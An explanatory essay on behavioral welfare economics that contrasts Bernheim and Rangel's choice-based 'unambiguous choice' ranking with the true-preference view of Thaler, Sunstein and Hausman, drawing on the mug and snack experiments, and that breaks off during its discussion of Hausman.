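# Choice-Based and True-Preference Welfare Analysis in Behavioral Economics

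## Why inconsistent choices are a problem for welfare economics

Welfare economics studies whether a change, such as a new tax or a new road, leaves people better or worse off. For most of the field's modern history, economists have used people's choices as evidence. If a person picks one thing when she could have had another, they conclude that she is better off with the thing she picked. Behavioral economics, which applies findings from psychology to economic decisions, has made that inference harder. A person may choose differently from the same options when only their presentation changes, and her choices then support opposite conclusions about what is good for her. Behavioral welfare economists try to draw conclusions about welfare despite such inconsistencies. They disagree over whether people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices, and over whether welfare analysis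 requires such preferences.

### From choice to welfare

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure. On that view, a person prefers whatever gives her more pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure and that economists should use only rankings. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice alone. Few economists have followed him that far, and most still think of a preference as something in the mind. But the practice of inferring a person's ranking from her choices became common, under the name of revealed preference.

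In the simplest case, x is revealed preferred to y if a person takes x rather than y when she can have either. An analyst learns little from one such choice. To rank all her options, the analyst needs her choices to be consistent. The usual condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if she is willing to take x when y is available, she never takes y and refuses x from another set that contains both.

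The axiom matters because a person's choices satisfy it if and only if a complete and transitive ranking accounts for all of them. Schenone (2023) restates and examines this classic result in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*. A complete ranking compares every pair of options, with ties allowed. In a transitive ranking, if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

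Choices can fail to fit a ranking in two ways, and Schenone gives a small example of each. A shopper choosing between pairs of fruit takes apples over everything else, is happy with either bananas or kiwis, and puts dates last. These choices form a ranking, but when offered all four fruits she is willing to take apples or dates, which the ranking does not explain. A traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels but is indifferent between Korea and either city. Offered all three, he is willing to go to Amsterdam or Korea, as his pairwise choices would suggest. But those pairwise choices do not form a ranking, because in a ranking two cities that both tie with Korea would also tie with each other.

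A consistent ranking of options is still not a ranking of how well a person's life goes. Some further premises have to connect them, and Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, lists three that standard welfare economics relies on:

1. Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments.
3. Those preferences guide our choices, and when we choose we seek to benefit ourselves.

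Suppose a policy will lead Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. The three premises let an economist replace the question of whether this is good for her, which seems a matter of opinion, with the factual question of whether she would choose the salad. Bernheim defends the first premise partly on the liberal ground that it is her life and partly because nobody else has access to her experience. He grants that philosophers have other accounts of well-being that are not based on satisfying preferences, but sets that dispute aside. The evidence from behavioral economics bears most directly on the second premise. Without coherent preferences, Norma may be the best judge of her own well-being and still judge it differently from one day to the next.

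### Two readings of revealed preference

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two reasons for basing welfare judgements on people's choices, which economists had seldom needed to tell apart. On what we may call the evidence reading, a person has her own aims and her choices reveal them, so the analyst respects the choices because he respects the aims. On the direct reading, the analyst respects the choices because they are hers, whatever explains them. Preferences and utility functions then help to summarise and predict behaviour, but they are not themselves a standard of welfare.

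If a person's choices satisfy the weak axiom, analysts who treat them as evidence of what she wants and analysts who base welfare on choice alone will rank her options the same way and give the same advice. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) points out that, in this case, saying x is revealed preferred to y is equivalent to saying she chooses x when offered only x and y.

Even this agreement depends on an assumption, namely that well-being depends only on the thing chosen. Bernheim constructs a case where it does not. Let g(x) stand for how virtuous option x is, and f(x) for whatever else x contributes to a person's well-being. She feels guilty whenever she passes over the most virtuous option available, so that her well-being is

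f(x) − α[max g − g(x)],

where max g is the virtue of the best option on the menu and α is the weight of guilt. If α is very large, she always takes the most virtuous option. Her choices are then perfectly consistent, the bracket is always zero, and her well-being equals f(x), which has no influence on what she chooses. An analyst who read her choices as evidence of her well-being would learn nothing about it. Standard welfare analysis rules such cases out from the start.

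Suppose a person chooses x over y when she decides on the day, but y over x when she decides the day before. On the evidence reading, if she has one settled set of aims, at least one of these choices misrepresents them. To know which, the analyst needs a theory of how aims turn into choices and where the process goes wrong. Bernheim objects that many such theories will fit any given pattern of behaviour, and that economists have trouble justifying the assumptions that would single one out. On the direct reading, the analyst needs no such theory but cannot appeal to anything beyond the choices themselves. Both choices therefore count, and they give opposite guidance about x and y.

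### Choice reversals and the circumstances of choice

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by two components. The first is the set X of options the person can have, given the information available to her. The second is an ancillary condition d, a feature of the situation that may affect what she chooses but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare. Many writers call it a frame. Examples include the order in which a shop displays its goods and, in many analyses, the default on a form and the hour at which a person decides. C(X, d) denotes the options she is willing to take. A choice reversal occurs when she chooses differently from the same options because only the ancillary condition has changed, so that C(X, d′) differs from C(X, d″). Many authors call this a preference reversal. Bernheim and Rangel think "choice reversal" is more precise, and the term leaves open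 whether any preference has changed. Choices, preferences and judgments are context-dependent if they vary with ancillary conditions.

An analyst could eliminate every reversal by redescribing the options. "The mug I already own" and "the mug I might get" would become two different goods, and a person could value them differently without being inconsistent. But each good would then appear in only one kind of situation, so the analyst could not use any choice to guide another decision.

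Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest testing whether a feature would still mean the same thing if a planner made the decision. A planner who has to give someone a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But "chosen by her at four o'clock" stops being true as soon as the planner decides. Features like colour belong to the option, while features like the time of her choice can count as ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may want to classify features differently.

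### The mug and the snack

Two experiments recur in this literature. The first, in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), used coffee mugs. The experimenters randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada into sellers, buyers and choosers. Each seller received a mug and said whether she would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Buyers said whether they would pay each of those prices for a mug. Choosers, who had no mug either, said for each amount whether they would rather have a mug or the cash. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. In a repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, this time with the price tags left on the mugs, the medians were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

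Sellers and choosers are the groups to compare because they faced the same options. Each would leave with either a mug or a sum of money, and neither group was richer than the other. Kahneman and colleagues explain the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. On this account, sellers think about losing a mug, while choosers think about gaining one.

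The experimenters also tested whether confusion about the procedure or a habit of haggling could explain the low volume of trade. In earlier rounds, students traded tokens with a fixed cash value under the same rules later used for mugs, pens and other goods. Either explanation should have reduced trade in tokens as well. But token trade reached 91 per cent of the predicted volume, compared with 31 per cent for the goods, and repeating the markets did not close the gap.

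Each student was in only one group, so the experimenters never saw anyone reverse a choice. We can only infer from random assignment that a typical student would have named a higher price as a seller than as a chooser, but the inference is reasonable because the gap was large and appeared again in the second sample.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to arrive a week later. The employees could choose an apple, a banana, or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or a bag of crisps. Half chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The study split each half again by whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon, making four groups of 50.

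| Delivery a week later | Chose an unhealthy snack, deciding late in the afternoon | Chose an unhealthy snack, deciding after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | 78% | 56% |
| After lunch | 44% | 26% |

The two rows show that people allowed for how hungry they would be when the snack came. But their hunger when choosing also shifted their choices, by about 20 percentage points, although it would be long gone by the time they ate. (The experimenters inferred hunger from the time of day and did not measure it.) Bernheim and Rangel class hunger as relevant to welfare. That is plainly right for hunger at the time of eating, since a hungry person gets more from a Mars bar. But hunger at the time of choosing, a week earlier, looks like an ancillary condition by their own test, because it would no longer apply if somebody else placed the order.

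When Read and van Leeuwen came back with the snacks, they let the same people choose again. In each of the four groups, between 62 and 82 per cent of those who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy, while no more than 8 per cent of the others switched to fruit. A change in hunger cannot fully explain this, because two of the groups made both choices at the same time of day.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the extra weight that people give to immediate rewards, and they use a numerical example to show how this could reverse a choice. A healthy snack is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, an unhealthy one is worth 100 at each point, and a person counts future value at half. If the person chooses a snack to eat immediately, the healthy one is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so they choose the unhealthy one. If they choose one period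 ahead, all the value is in the future, so the totals are 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and 0.5 × 200 = 100, and they choose the healthy one.

### Why neither result shows which choice is right

The arithmetic accounts for both decisions but doesn't settle whether the discount of one half belongs in a measure of the person's welfare. Without the discount, the healthy snack comes out ahead, 225 to 200, but removing it is a judgment about what is good for her, and the analyst needs some other basis for that judgment. Bernheim and Rangel describe two opposing views of such decisions. Some would trust the choice made in advance, on the grounds that it is less exposed to lapses of self-control. Others would trust the choice made on the spot, on the grounds that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar.

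Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that an inconsistency between two choices shows that something is wrong with the pair, but not which choice is at fault. It would be hard to argue that being told one owns a mug is a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, and in that sense the effect seems irrational. But this does not settle whether the sellers' valuation of $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. The answer matters because a scheme that supplied such mugs at $5 each would be worth its cost by the sellers' valuation but not by the choosers'.

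Sometimes an outside standard can identify mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of household energy. Rival suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. Calling that a mistake is fairly safe, because price ranks the offers independently of anyone's perceptions. No comparable standard ranks a mug against cash, or an apple against a Mars bar. Asking people how satisfied they are does not obviously help, since judgments of happiness also depend on context. The weight people give to one part of their lives depends on whether they happen to be thinking about it.

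The experimenters' own interpretations do not settle which choices should count. Kahneman and colleagues hold that many gaps between buying and selling prices are not mistakes, because ownership really does affect preferences. If so, people have two genuine valuations of the mug, and the analyst still has to choose between them. Read and van Leeuwen start from the principle that what should count is the preferences people will have when the consequences arrive. Taken literally, this would favour the unhealthy snacks, which most people chose when the time came, yet the same paper classes those snacks as "vices".

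Economists have proposed two main remedies. Bernheim and Rangel let both conflicting choices stand, and rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation the analyst accepts as a guide to welfare. They call this relation unambiguous choice, written P*. Many behavioral economists instead treat the inconsistency as an error and try to reconstruct the person's true preferences, meaning the consistent ones she would have acted on had she reasoned correctly. This procedure is known as preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes an error-free rational agent inside each human being, and that its proponents take this agent's rationality for granted without ever describing its psychology.

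## The choice-based view: rank options only where choices agree

An analyst who follows Bernheim and Rangel in leaving conflicts between choices unresolved needs to know what people choose in which circumstances, from observation or a reliable predictive model, but doesn't need to know why. The method is the same whether the choices come from preferences, habits or rules of thumb.

### From choice situations to a ranking

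An option can be an apple, a lottery, or a lifetime's consumption. A menu, X, is the set of options a person can choose from. Bernheim and Rangel call a menu together with an ancillary condition, (X, d), a generalized choice situation. If a canteen can list the same three dishes in two orders, there is one menu but two generalized choice situations. As before, C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in a situation.

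The analyst then chooses the welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations he will use to judge welfare. He may include every situation that his theory of behaviour covers, or exclude some because he has reason to distrust the choices made in them. What counts as a good reason is disputed. Bernheim and Rangel assume only that every finite menu appears in the domain under at least one ancillary condition, and that the person chooses something in every situation, though "take nothing" can be an option.

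They can now define unambiguous choice:

x P* y if, in every welfare-relevant situation (X, d) with both x and y on the menu, y is not in C(X, d).

In other words, she never takes y when she could have had x. The definition covers large menus as well as pairs, so she may sometimes pass over both x and y for something else. P* also has a weak counterpart, R′, which allows for ties:

x R′ y if, in every such situation, x is in C(X, d) whenever y is.

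Here she may be willing to choose y, but only when she would also be willing to choose x. If she always chooses exactly one option, P* and R′ make the same comparisons between different options. If her choices satisfy the standard axioms and never depend on ancillary conditions, P* is the ordinary revealed preference relation.

A person might behave like the median seller in the mug experiment if she owned a mug, and like the median chooser if she did not. In either role, she would choose $8 over the mug and the mug over $3, so P* ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $3. But she would keep the mug rather than take $5 as a seller, and take the $5 as a chooser, so P* leaves the mug and $5 unranked. P* also leaves an apple and a Mars bar unranked for someone who orders the apple a week ahead but takes the Mars bar on the day.

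### Why the ranking has no cycles

A welfare ranking that contains a cycle is no use as a guide. If an adviser held that a is better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, he could advise a client to swap a for c, then c for b, then b for a. She would end up with a again, possibly after paying a fee for each swap.

P* cannot produce such a circle. Suppose that x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to x_N P* x₁, and that all N options are on one menu. She never takes x₂ because x₁ is available, she never takes x₃ because x₂ is available, and so on through x_N. She never takes x₁ either, because x_N is available. She would therefore take nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something.

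Bernheim and Rangel prove the slightly stronger result that a circle is impossible even if only one link is P* and the others are R′. Suppose x₁ P* x₂. Then she never chooses x₂ from the menu of all the options. She chooses x₃ only if she is also willing to choose x₂, so she never chooses x₃ either, and continuing around the circle again rules out every option. An analyst can therefore read P* as "better than" and R′ as "no worse than" without contradiction.

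The absence of cycles also guarantees that every finite menu contains at least one option that P* ranks nothing above. If we start from any option and keep moving to a higher-ranked one, we never return to an earlier option, so on a finite menu we must eventually reach one with nothing ranked above it. Bernheim and Rangel call such an option a weak individual welfare optimum, or welfare optimum for short.

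They illustrate all this with a person who faces four menus, with no ancillary conditions to complicate matters:

| Menu | What she takes | Welfare optima under P* |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a |
| {b, c} | b | b |
| {a, c} | c | a and c |
| {a, b, c} | a | a |

Two menus contain both a and b, and she takes a from each, so a P* b. Two contain both b and c, and she takes b from one and a from the other, but never c, so b P* c. Her choices conflict on a and c, since she takes c from the pair and a from the menu of three. P* therefore leaves a and c unranked, so it is not transitive. Moving from c to b or from b to a makes her better off, yet moving directly from c to a does not count as an improvement. An analyst can say only that c is not unambiguously better than a.

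Now suppose the analyst knew only what she takes from the three pairs. He would find the cycle a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and every option on the menu of three would look improvable. The proof still holds, because it assumes that the domain includes every finite menu, and this domain lacks {a, b, c}. The analyst has to find out, or predict, what she would take from all three. Once he learns that she takes a, he can no longer say that c P* a, and the cycle disappears.

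The table also has an odd entry, in which a is a welfare optimum in {a, c} although she takes only c. Bernheim and Rangel defend such results with an example loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever her options are strawberry, one other flavour, or nothing. Offered thirty flavours including strawberry, she takes nothing. We could say that taking nothing is best for her here, because she chose it, or that strawberry is best, because she prefers it to every alternative when the decision is less overwhelming. Her choices alone do not settle the matter, and under P* both strawberry and nothing are welfare optima on the long menu. The example persuades partly because we can see why thirty flavours would put someone off. We have no such explanation for her choice between a and c, where P* counts a as an optimum only because of what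 she did with a different menu.

### The most discerning ranking that overrules no choice

Many other relations could serve as a measure of welfare. Bernheim and Rangel consider only those that never rank one option above another that the person chose from the same menu in a welfare-relevant situation. P* meets this condition by definition. So does a relation that ranks nothing, but it is useless for comparing options.

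By their Theorem 2, P* makes every comparison that can be made by any relation that respects all welfare-relevant choices. Suppose that some relation Q ranks x above y but P* does not. Then in at least one welfare-relevant situation, the person chooses y although x is available. Ranking x above y implies that she could have done better, so an analyst who adds this comparison to P* overrules a choice that he has agreed to respect.

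In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim derives P* differently, from three requirements for a welfare relation. It must have no cycles, it must rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it must never rank an available alternative above an option the person chose within the domain. Only P* meets all three. The second requires the relation to include every comparison in P*, and the third rules out any others. Bernheim defends the third by arguing that the analyst has already removed mistaken choices in setting the domain, so any reason to call a remaining choice a mistake would have been a reason to remove it then.

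This argument gives each choice either full weight or none. If someone takes x rather than y under ninety-nine display orders and y under the hundredth, P* leaves x and y unranked, just as it would if the orders had split evenly. Bernheim and Rangel point out that an analyst who wanted to follow the majority could count it in many ways. An analyst can produce any number of slight variations of one ancillary condition, and the rare condition may be the one in which people decide best. These are good reasons to distrust a simple count, but they do not show that one contrary choice should always block a comparison.

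The rule also makes it harder to justify "nudges", changes in presentation meant to steer people towards better decisions. If both of the canteen's display orders belong to the welfare-relevant domain, whatever a diner picks under either order is a welfare optimum, so nobody can claim that switching from one order to the other made her better off. Anyone defending the switch must first give a reason for disregarding the choices people make under the old order.

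### When P* amounts to unanimity among "selves"

Some economists describe a person whose choices vary with circumstances as a collection of selves, one for each circumstance. They count an option as better for her if every self prefers it, just as economists call a policy a Pareto improvement when it benefits everybody. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* gives the same answer under two conditions. Every menu must occur with every ancillary condition, and under each condition d her choices must maximise some utility function u_d. Then

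x P* y exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every d.

If every self strictly prefers x to y, the person never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, if x P* y, she never chooses y from the menu {x, y} under any ancillary condition. She must therefore choose only x, so each self strictly prefers x to y.

Both conditions hold for a pattern that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called coherent arbitrariness. An arbitrary number that someone has just seen, known as an anchor, shifts her valuations, but for any given anchor she chooses consistently. Bernheim and Rangel represent her choices between quantities y and z of two goods by the function

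u(y) + d·v(z),

where d measures the effect of the anchor and lies between a lowest value d_L and a highest value d_H. Because d enters linearly, one bundle beats another under every anchor if it does so at both extremes, and the analyst need check only those two. With a given budget, she buys one bundle at d_L and another at d_H. All the affordable bundles on the budget line between them are welfare optima, and there are no others.

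An analyst can use this result without believing that a person contains several decision-makers. But when the ancillary condition is the date of the decision, P* can differ from unanimity among dated selves, because some menus cannot occur on some dates. For example, nobody can choose today what to consume last year. This difference matters for judgments about saving.

Unanimity among choices is also a weaker condition than unanimity among motives. Bernheim discusses a proposal by Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman in which a person has many motives and settles conflicts between them by something like a vote. On that account, even someone who always chooses x over y may have motives that favor y, so the analyst can conclude only that x *may* be better for her by every motive. Under P*, always choosing x over y is enough to rank x above y, because the analyst does not consider the motives behind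 the choices.

### Ranges instead of single values

Applied economists usually want to know how much something is worth in money, and where choices conflict, P* gives a range. Bernheim imagines someone who would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. He concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and no more than $5 to her, and does not try to narrow the range. A public scheme that supplied the object would therefore be worth its cost at $2 but not at $6, while at $4 the range does not settle the question. Observing the same choices more often would not shrink the range, as a larger sample would shrink a survey's margin of error.

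For policies that change prices or other circumstances, economists use the compensating variation, the payment that would make up for the change. When choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel need two versions. Let x be anything the person would choose before the change, and y anything she would choose after it with a payment of m′. Then

- CV-A is the lowest m such that y P* x for every m′ ≥ m;
- CV-B is the highest m such that x P* y for every m′ ≤ m.

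Any payment above CV-A is clearly enough, any payment below CV-B is clearly too little, and her choices conflict for payments between the two. Strictly, CV-A and CV-B are limits that the payment may approach without reaching.

In a hypothetical example, a shopper who already has z units of a good values a little more of it at d(10 − z) dollars per unit, where d depends on the frame, and values her remaining money at face value. Each time she shops, d is 1. She buys 6 units at a price of $4 and 4 units when the price rises to $6. She spends $24 both times, so her only loss is two units of the good, worth 10d dollars (the area under her demand curve between 4 and 6 units). A conventional analyst would set d at 1 and compensation at $10. But if d can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.2 in welfare-relevant frames, CV-B is $9 and CV-A is $12. A payment of $13 would be enough under all of these frames,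 $11 under only some, and $8 under none.

With these measures, unlike the usual one, the payments that compensate for each of two successive changes need not add up to the payment that compensates for both at once. Bernheim and Rangel do not see this as a problem, and recommend assessing such changes together. They also prove that CV-A and CV-B both approach the conventional figure as a person's choices come closer to maximising a single utility function. An economist who ignores slight inconsistencies will therefore make only a small error.

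### Judgments constructed for the occasion

In 2008 Bernheim left open why we should defer to choices. Choices might be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them might lead to better government, or they might deserve respect simply as choices. By 2016 he no longer agreed with everything he had written earlier, and he gave the same formal framework a more definite foundation in an account of what people do when they choose.

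Bernheim describes being troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, with no overall sensation of well-being that combines these feelings. He weighs them up only when he has to choose something or answer a question about how his life is going. The weights can depend on what the situation brings to mind, so he may reach different answers on different occasions. Psychologists call preferences formed in this way "constructed". On this view, "true preferences" are a fiction that may help economists predict behaviour, but there is nothing in a person's head for economists to recover. Consistent choices show only that a person weighs things up in much the same way each time.

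Bernheim therefore gives up the premise that coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments. He still holds that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, provided we understand what our options lead to, and that people try to benefit themselves when they choose. So two conflicting choices can both be sound. A person who values an object at $3 on one occasion and $5 on another need not have made a mistake either time, and there may be no single correct value.

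If people construct their judgments afresh each time, P* would leave some pairs of options unranked however much we learned. Bernheim sometimes attributes gaps in the ranking to the limits of our knowledge, which is right where more evidence might show that one of the conflicting choices was a mistake. He argues that judgments are constructed largely from introspection, saying that this view rings truer to him than the alternatives. His formal results do not depend on it, so an analyst who believed in true preferences but had no way to find them could also use P*.

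### Why choices rather than reports of happiness

Bernheim argues that choices should count for more than survey answers about happiness, even if both are judgments constructed for the occasion, mainly because they serve different purposes. A policy-maker has to select something with a view to people's well-being, and Norma weighs the different parts of her experience for that same purpose when she chooses for herself. When she answers a survey, she weighs them to answer a question, and how she does so depends on what she takes the words to mean.

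At a party Norma says she would be happier with wine than with soda, but she takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her choice takes account of the drive, which her answer about happiness leaves out. A broader question about satisfaction with life might lead her to consider the drive, but it would not settle how much weight each consideration should get. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates this problem with a man named Norman, who rates his hunger at 3 and his fatigue at 6, where higher is better and nothing else affects how he feels. If he rates his happiness at 4, he has given hunger twice as much weight as fatigue, while a satisfaction rating of 5 would mean he has given fatigue twice as much weight as hunger. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst asks about "happiness" or "satisfaction", and the concept of welfare gives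 no basis for choosing between the two words.

People may also overstate their happiness in surveys. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few respondents rated their present happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although such ratings were common when people described an earlier time. The researchers also asked one group how happy they would feel after some misfortune, and another group what they would *tell a survey* after it. The second group gave higher numbers. These preliminary findings suggest that people know survey answers overstate happiness.

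The scale itself is a further difficulty, because its numbers have no units. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. They may have adapted to their condition, or they may now use the middle of the scale for a new normal. Bernheim applies the same point to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that reported happiness does not rise as incomes grow over time. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, u a person's well-being now, and ū the level she has come to expect. If she reports

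m + u − ū,

then average reports will stay close to m however much life improves. A flat line on the graph is then compatible with growth that does people a great deal of good, and equally with growth that does them none.

Some of these objections apply to choices as well. Choices also shift with the wording of a question and the circumstances in which people answer it, as Bernheim grants, so inconsistency is no reason to prefer one kind of evidence to the other. The case for relying on choices therefore depends mainly on the argument from purpose, which is a good one where people choose with their own benefit in mind and know what they are choosing between.

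Bernheim still thinks surveys can help predict choices that we cannot observe. For instance, nobody makes a choice that noticeably changes the risk of an oil spill, but reports of well-being from different places may help estimate what people would pay to reduce that risk. An analyst can put the answers to several questions into one statistical model and see how well they predict choices together, without having to decide which question measures "real" well-being.

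### When the act of choosing matters

The argument from purpose assumes that a person choosing for herself and a planner choosing for her face the same decision. Bernheim and Rangel's planner test for ancillary conditions, here called the delegation test, is meant to ensure this by excluding features such as the time of day from the description of the options.

The test does not help if people also care about the act of choosing. If Norman cares about what he orders for lunch as well as what he eats, a planner cannot infer from his choices which meal is better for him when he doesn't order. Bernheim therefore assumes that people do not care about the experience of choosing, except as it affects what they get. He recommends this assumption as the least problematic way to get usable results, rather than as a true description of people.

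The assumption that people care only about outcomes, and not about who chooses them, is often false. Choosing can bring guilt, pride or anxiety, and these feelings may vanish or change when someone else decides. Bernheim and colleagues take an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money with a friend. She always splits it equally, because she could not bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Yet she would be delighted if somebody else decided to give her all of it. Her choices agree, so P* ranks the equal split above the selfish one, and a planner who imposed the equal split would give her the outcome she likes less. This is a more serious failure than leaving options unranked, because the analyst has no warning that the ranking is wrong.

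Norma's choices cannot show whether she would be better off deciding for herself or having a planner decide for her. Let U(X, x) be her well-being when she takes x from menu X, and add to it any function W(X) of the menu alone. Within a given menu, W adds the same amount to every option, so she chooses exactly as before. But by varying W, we can make any menu better or worse for her than any other.

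Letting her choose whether to decide does not reveal how she ranks the outcomes themselves. If she hands the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything, she is still responsible for the result, so she keeps the decision and splits the money. Bernheim and colleagues prove a general version of this for decisions with any number of stages. To learn her ranking, the analyst must assume that the highest-level choice, which sets all the others in motion, does not itself affect her emotionally, and he cannot test that assumption with the choice data he has.

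They respond by redefining each option as a bundle of feelings, including those that come from choosing. The analyst asks people what feelings each option produces, then infers from their choices how much weight they give each feeling. He can apply those weights to outcomes that somebody else selects, using the feelings people report when they don't choose for themselves. Because the weights are inferred from choices, they don't depend on the meaning of a word like "happiness".

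They tested this online with 2,800 participants. In a series of games, a participant chose between a more equal division of money and one that left a partner with nothing. At one end of the series, the participant could take $2 and give the partner $0.50, or take $4 and give the partner nothing. At the other end, the participant could take $2 and give the partner $2, or take $2.50 and give the partner nothing. The share who chose the more equal division rose from 32 to 83 per cent across the series. In other rounds, a computer picked one of these divisions. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness, overall satisfaction, and sense of fairness and of unfairness, each from 1 to 5.

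Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction helped to predict choices even among people with the same happiness and satisfaction ratings, so those two broad ratings did not capture everything people cared about. Bernheim and colleagues converted the results into dollars and found that participants were better off with the same division if the computer had picked it. The gain averaged $1.03 for the less equal divisions and $0.37 for the more equal ones. A planner who copied the participants' own choices would therefore overrate the equal divisions, overstating the share of people who were better off with them by between 7 and somewhat more than 15 per cent, depending on the game.

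In these rounds the computer did not reveal what it had passed over. In rounds where it did, the gain for the less equal divisions was still $0.76, but for the more equal ones it was $0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. The stakes were only a few dollars, and the dollar figures depend on participants meaning the same thing by a rating such as "guilt: 3" whether they or the computer made the decision. But the experiment does show that the problem can occur in practice.

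The proposed solution assumes that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind. Bernheim gave a reason to doubt this in 2008, when he imagined a pill that reproduces every sensation of a two-week holiday and convinces whoever takes it that the trip really happened. He suspected that many people would still choose the real holiday, and concluded that well-being probably includes more than sensations. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its method leaves out anything a person will never become aware of. A planner could use it to take account of Norma's guilt, but not of any wish that her friend really get the money, if she will never find out whether he did.

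## The true-preference view: correct choices for error and respect what remains

A household that uses 3,000 units of electricity a year can choose between two tariffs. One costs £100 a year plus 20p a unit, which comes to £700. The other has no standing charge but costs 25p a unit, which comes to £750. The household takes the second because "no standing charge" sounds cheaper, and pays £50 more for the same electricity. These figures are invented, but Infante and colleagues take their example of energy customers' mistakes from a 2010 study by Wilson and Price.

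If an analyst treats the tariffs as the options and gives this choice full weight, he cannot say that the cheaper tariff is better for the household. Bernheim and Rangel would let him drop the choice from the welfare-relevant domain if he had good reason to distrust it. Economists who believe in true preferences go further and measure the household's welfare by what it would have chosen if it had done the sum correctly.

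Defenders of the true-preference view think many other inconsistent choices are like the household's, in that the person wants something but an error of reasoning keeps her from choosing it.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized this view in *Nudge*, their 2008 book on steering people towards better decisions without removing any options. They want to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". They describe a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues read these two statements together as a standard of welfare based on the judgment the person herself would have reached under those conditions.

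On this standard, helping an adult to choose differs from ordinary paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrules a wish that is not a mistake, since the child really would enjoy more. In Thaler and Sunstein's typical case, an adult faces a long list of prescription drug plans, and someone who helps her find a suitable one can claim to be serving an aim she already has.

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. If diners tend to take whatever food is most prominent, a cafeteria director affects what they eat however she arranges the counter. She cannot give them what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food to make the diners best off.

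Even when P* does not rank a diner's two choices, one layout can still be better by Thaler and Sunstein's standard, provided that a fully attentive and self-controlled diner would want the same dish wherever it stood. If that diner's choice also varied with the layout, the director would have no fixed standard to work towards. The argument therefore needs true preferences that do not depend on context, and Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume this without defending it.

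Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, turns the idea into a rule for regulators. They should presume that people's choices about their own lives deserve respect, but only if the choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioral biases. Sunstein's examples include a man who would like to lose weight but doesn't know how many calories are in his restaurant lunches, and a woman who has long been meaning to apply for a tax credit "next month". In both cases, we can easily identify the person's aim and an obstacle to it. It is harder to judge the example of a car buyer who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear camera. She may be too optimistic about her driving, or she may have better uses for $75, and a regulator cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

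Sunstein distinguishes means paternalism, which helps people reach ends they already have, from ends paternalism, which overrides those ends. He compares means paternalism to a GPS device, which leaves the destination to the driver. Means paternalism can still be coercive. For example, a ban on trans fats could qualify if people want to stay healthy and the ban serves that end.

The presumption rests partly on John Stuart Mill's argument that people know far more about their own lives than any official does. Sunstein accepts this as a general rule, but replies that choosing well also requires people to predict how they will feel, sometimes about things they have never tried. An outsider with technical knowledge may predict this better than they can.

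Sunstein would also let regulators override some informed and unbiased choices, for instance when people risk an early death for too little in return. He urges great caution about this, because reasonable people weigh goods differently. But a regulator who overrides such choices is no longer making people better off as judged by themselves. This part of Sunstein's position therefore needs an account of what makes a life go well, which correcting errors does not supply.

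### Why a preference can be mistaken

In a 2012 book that Infante and colleagues discuss at length, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation". Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks bears on their value to her. This definition helps explain how a preference could be wrong, which would be hard to do if preferences were simply tastes.

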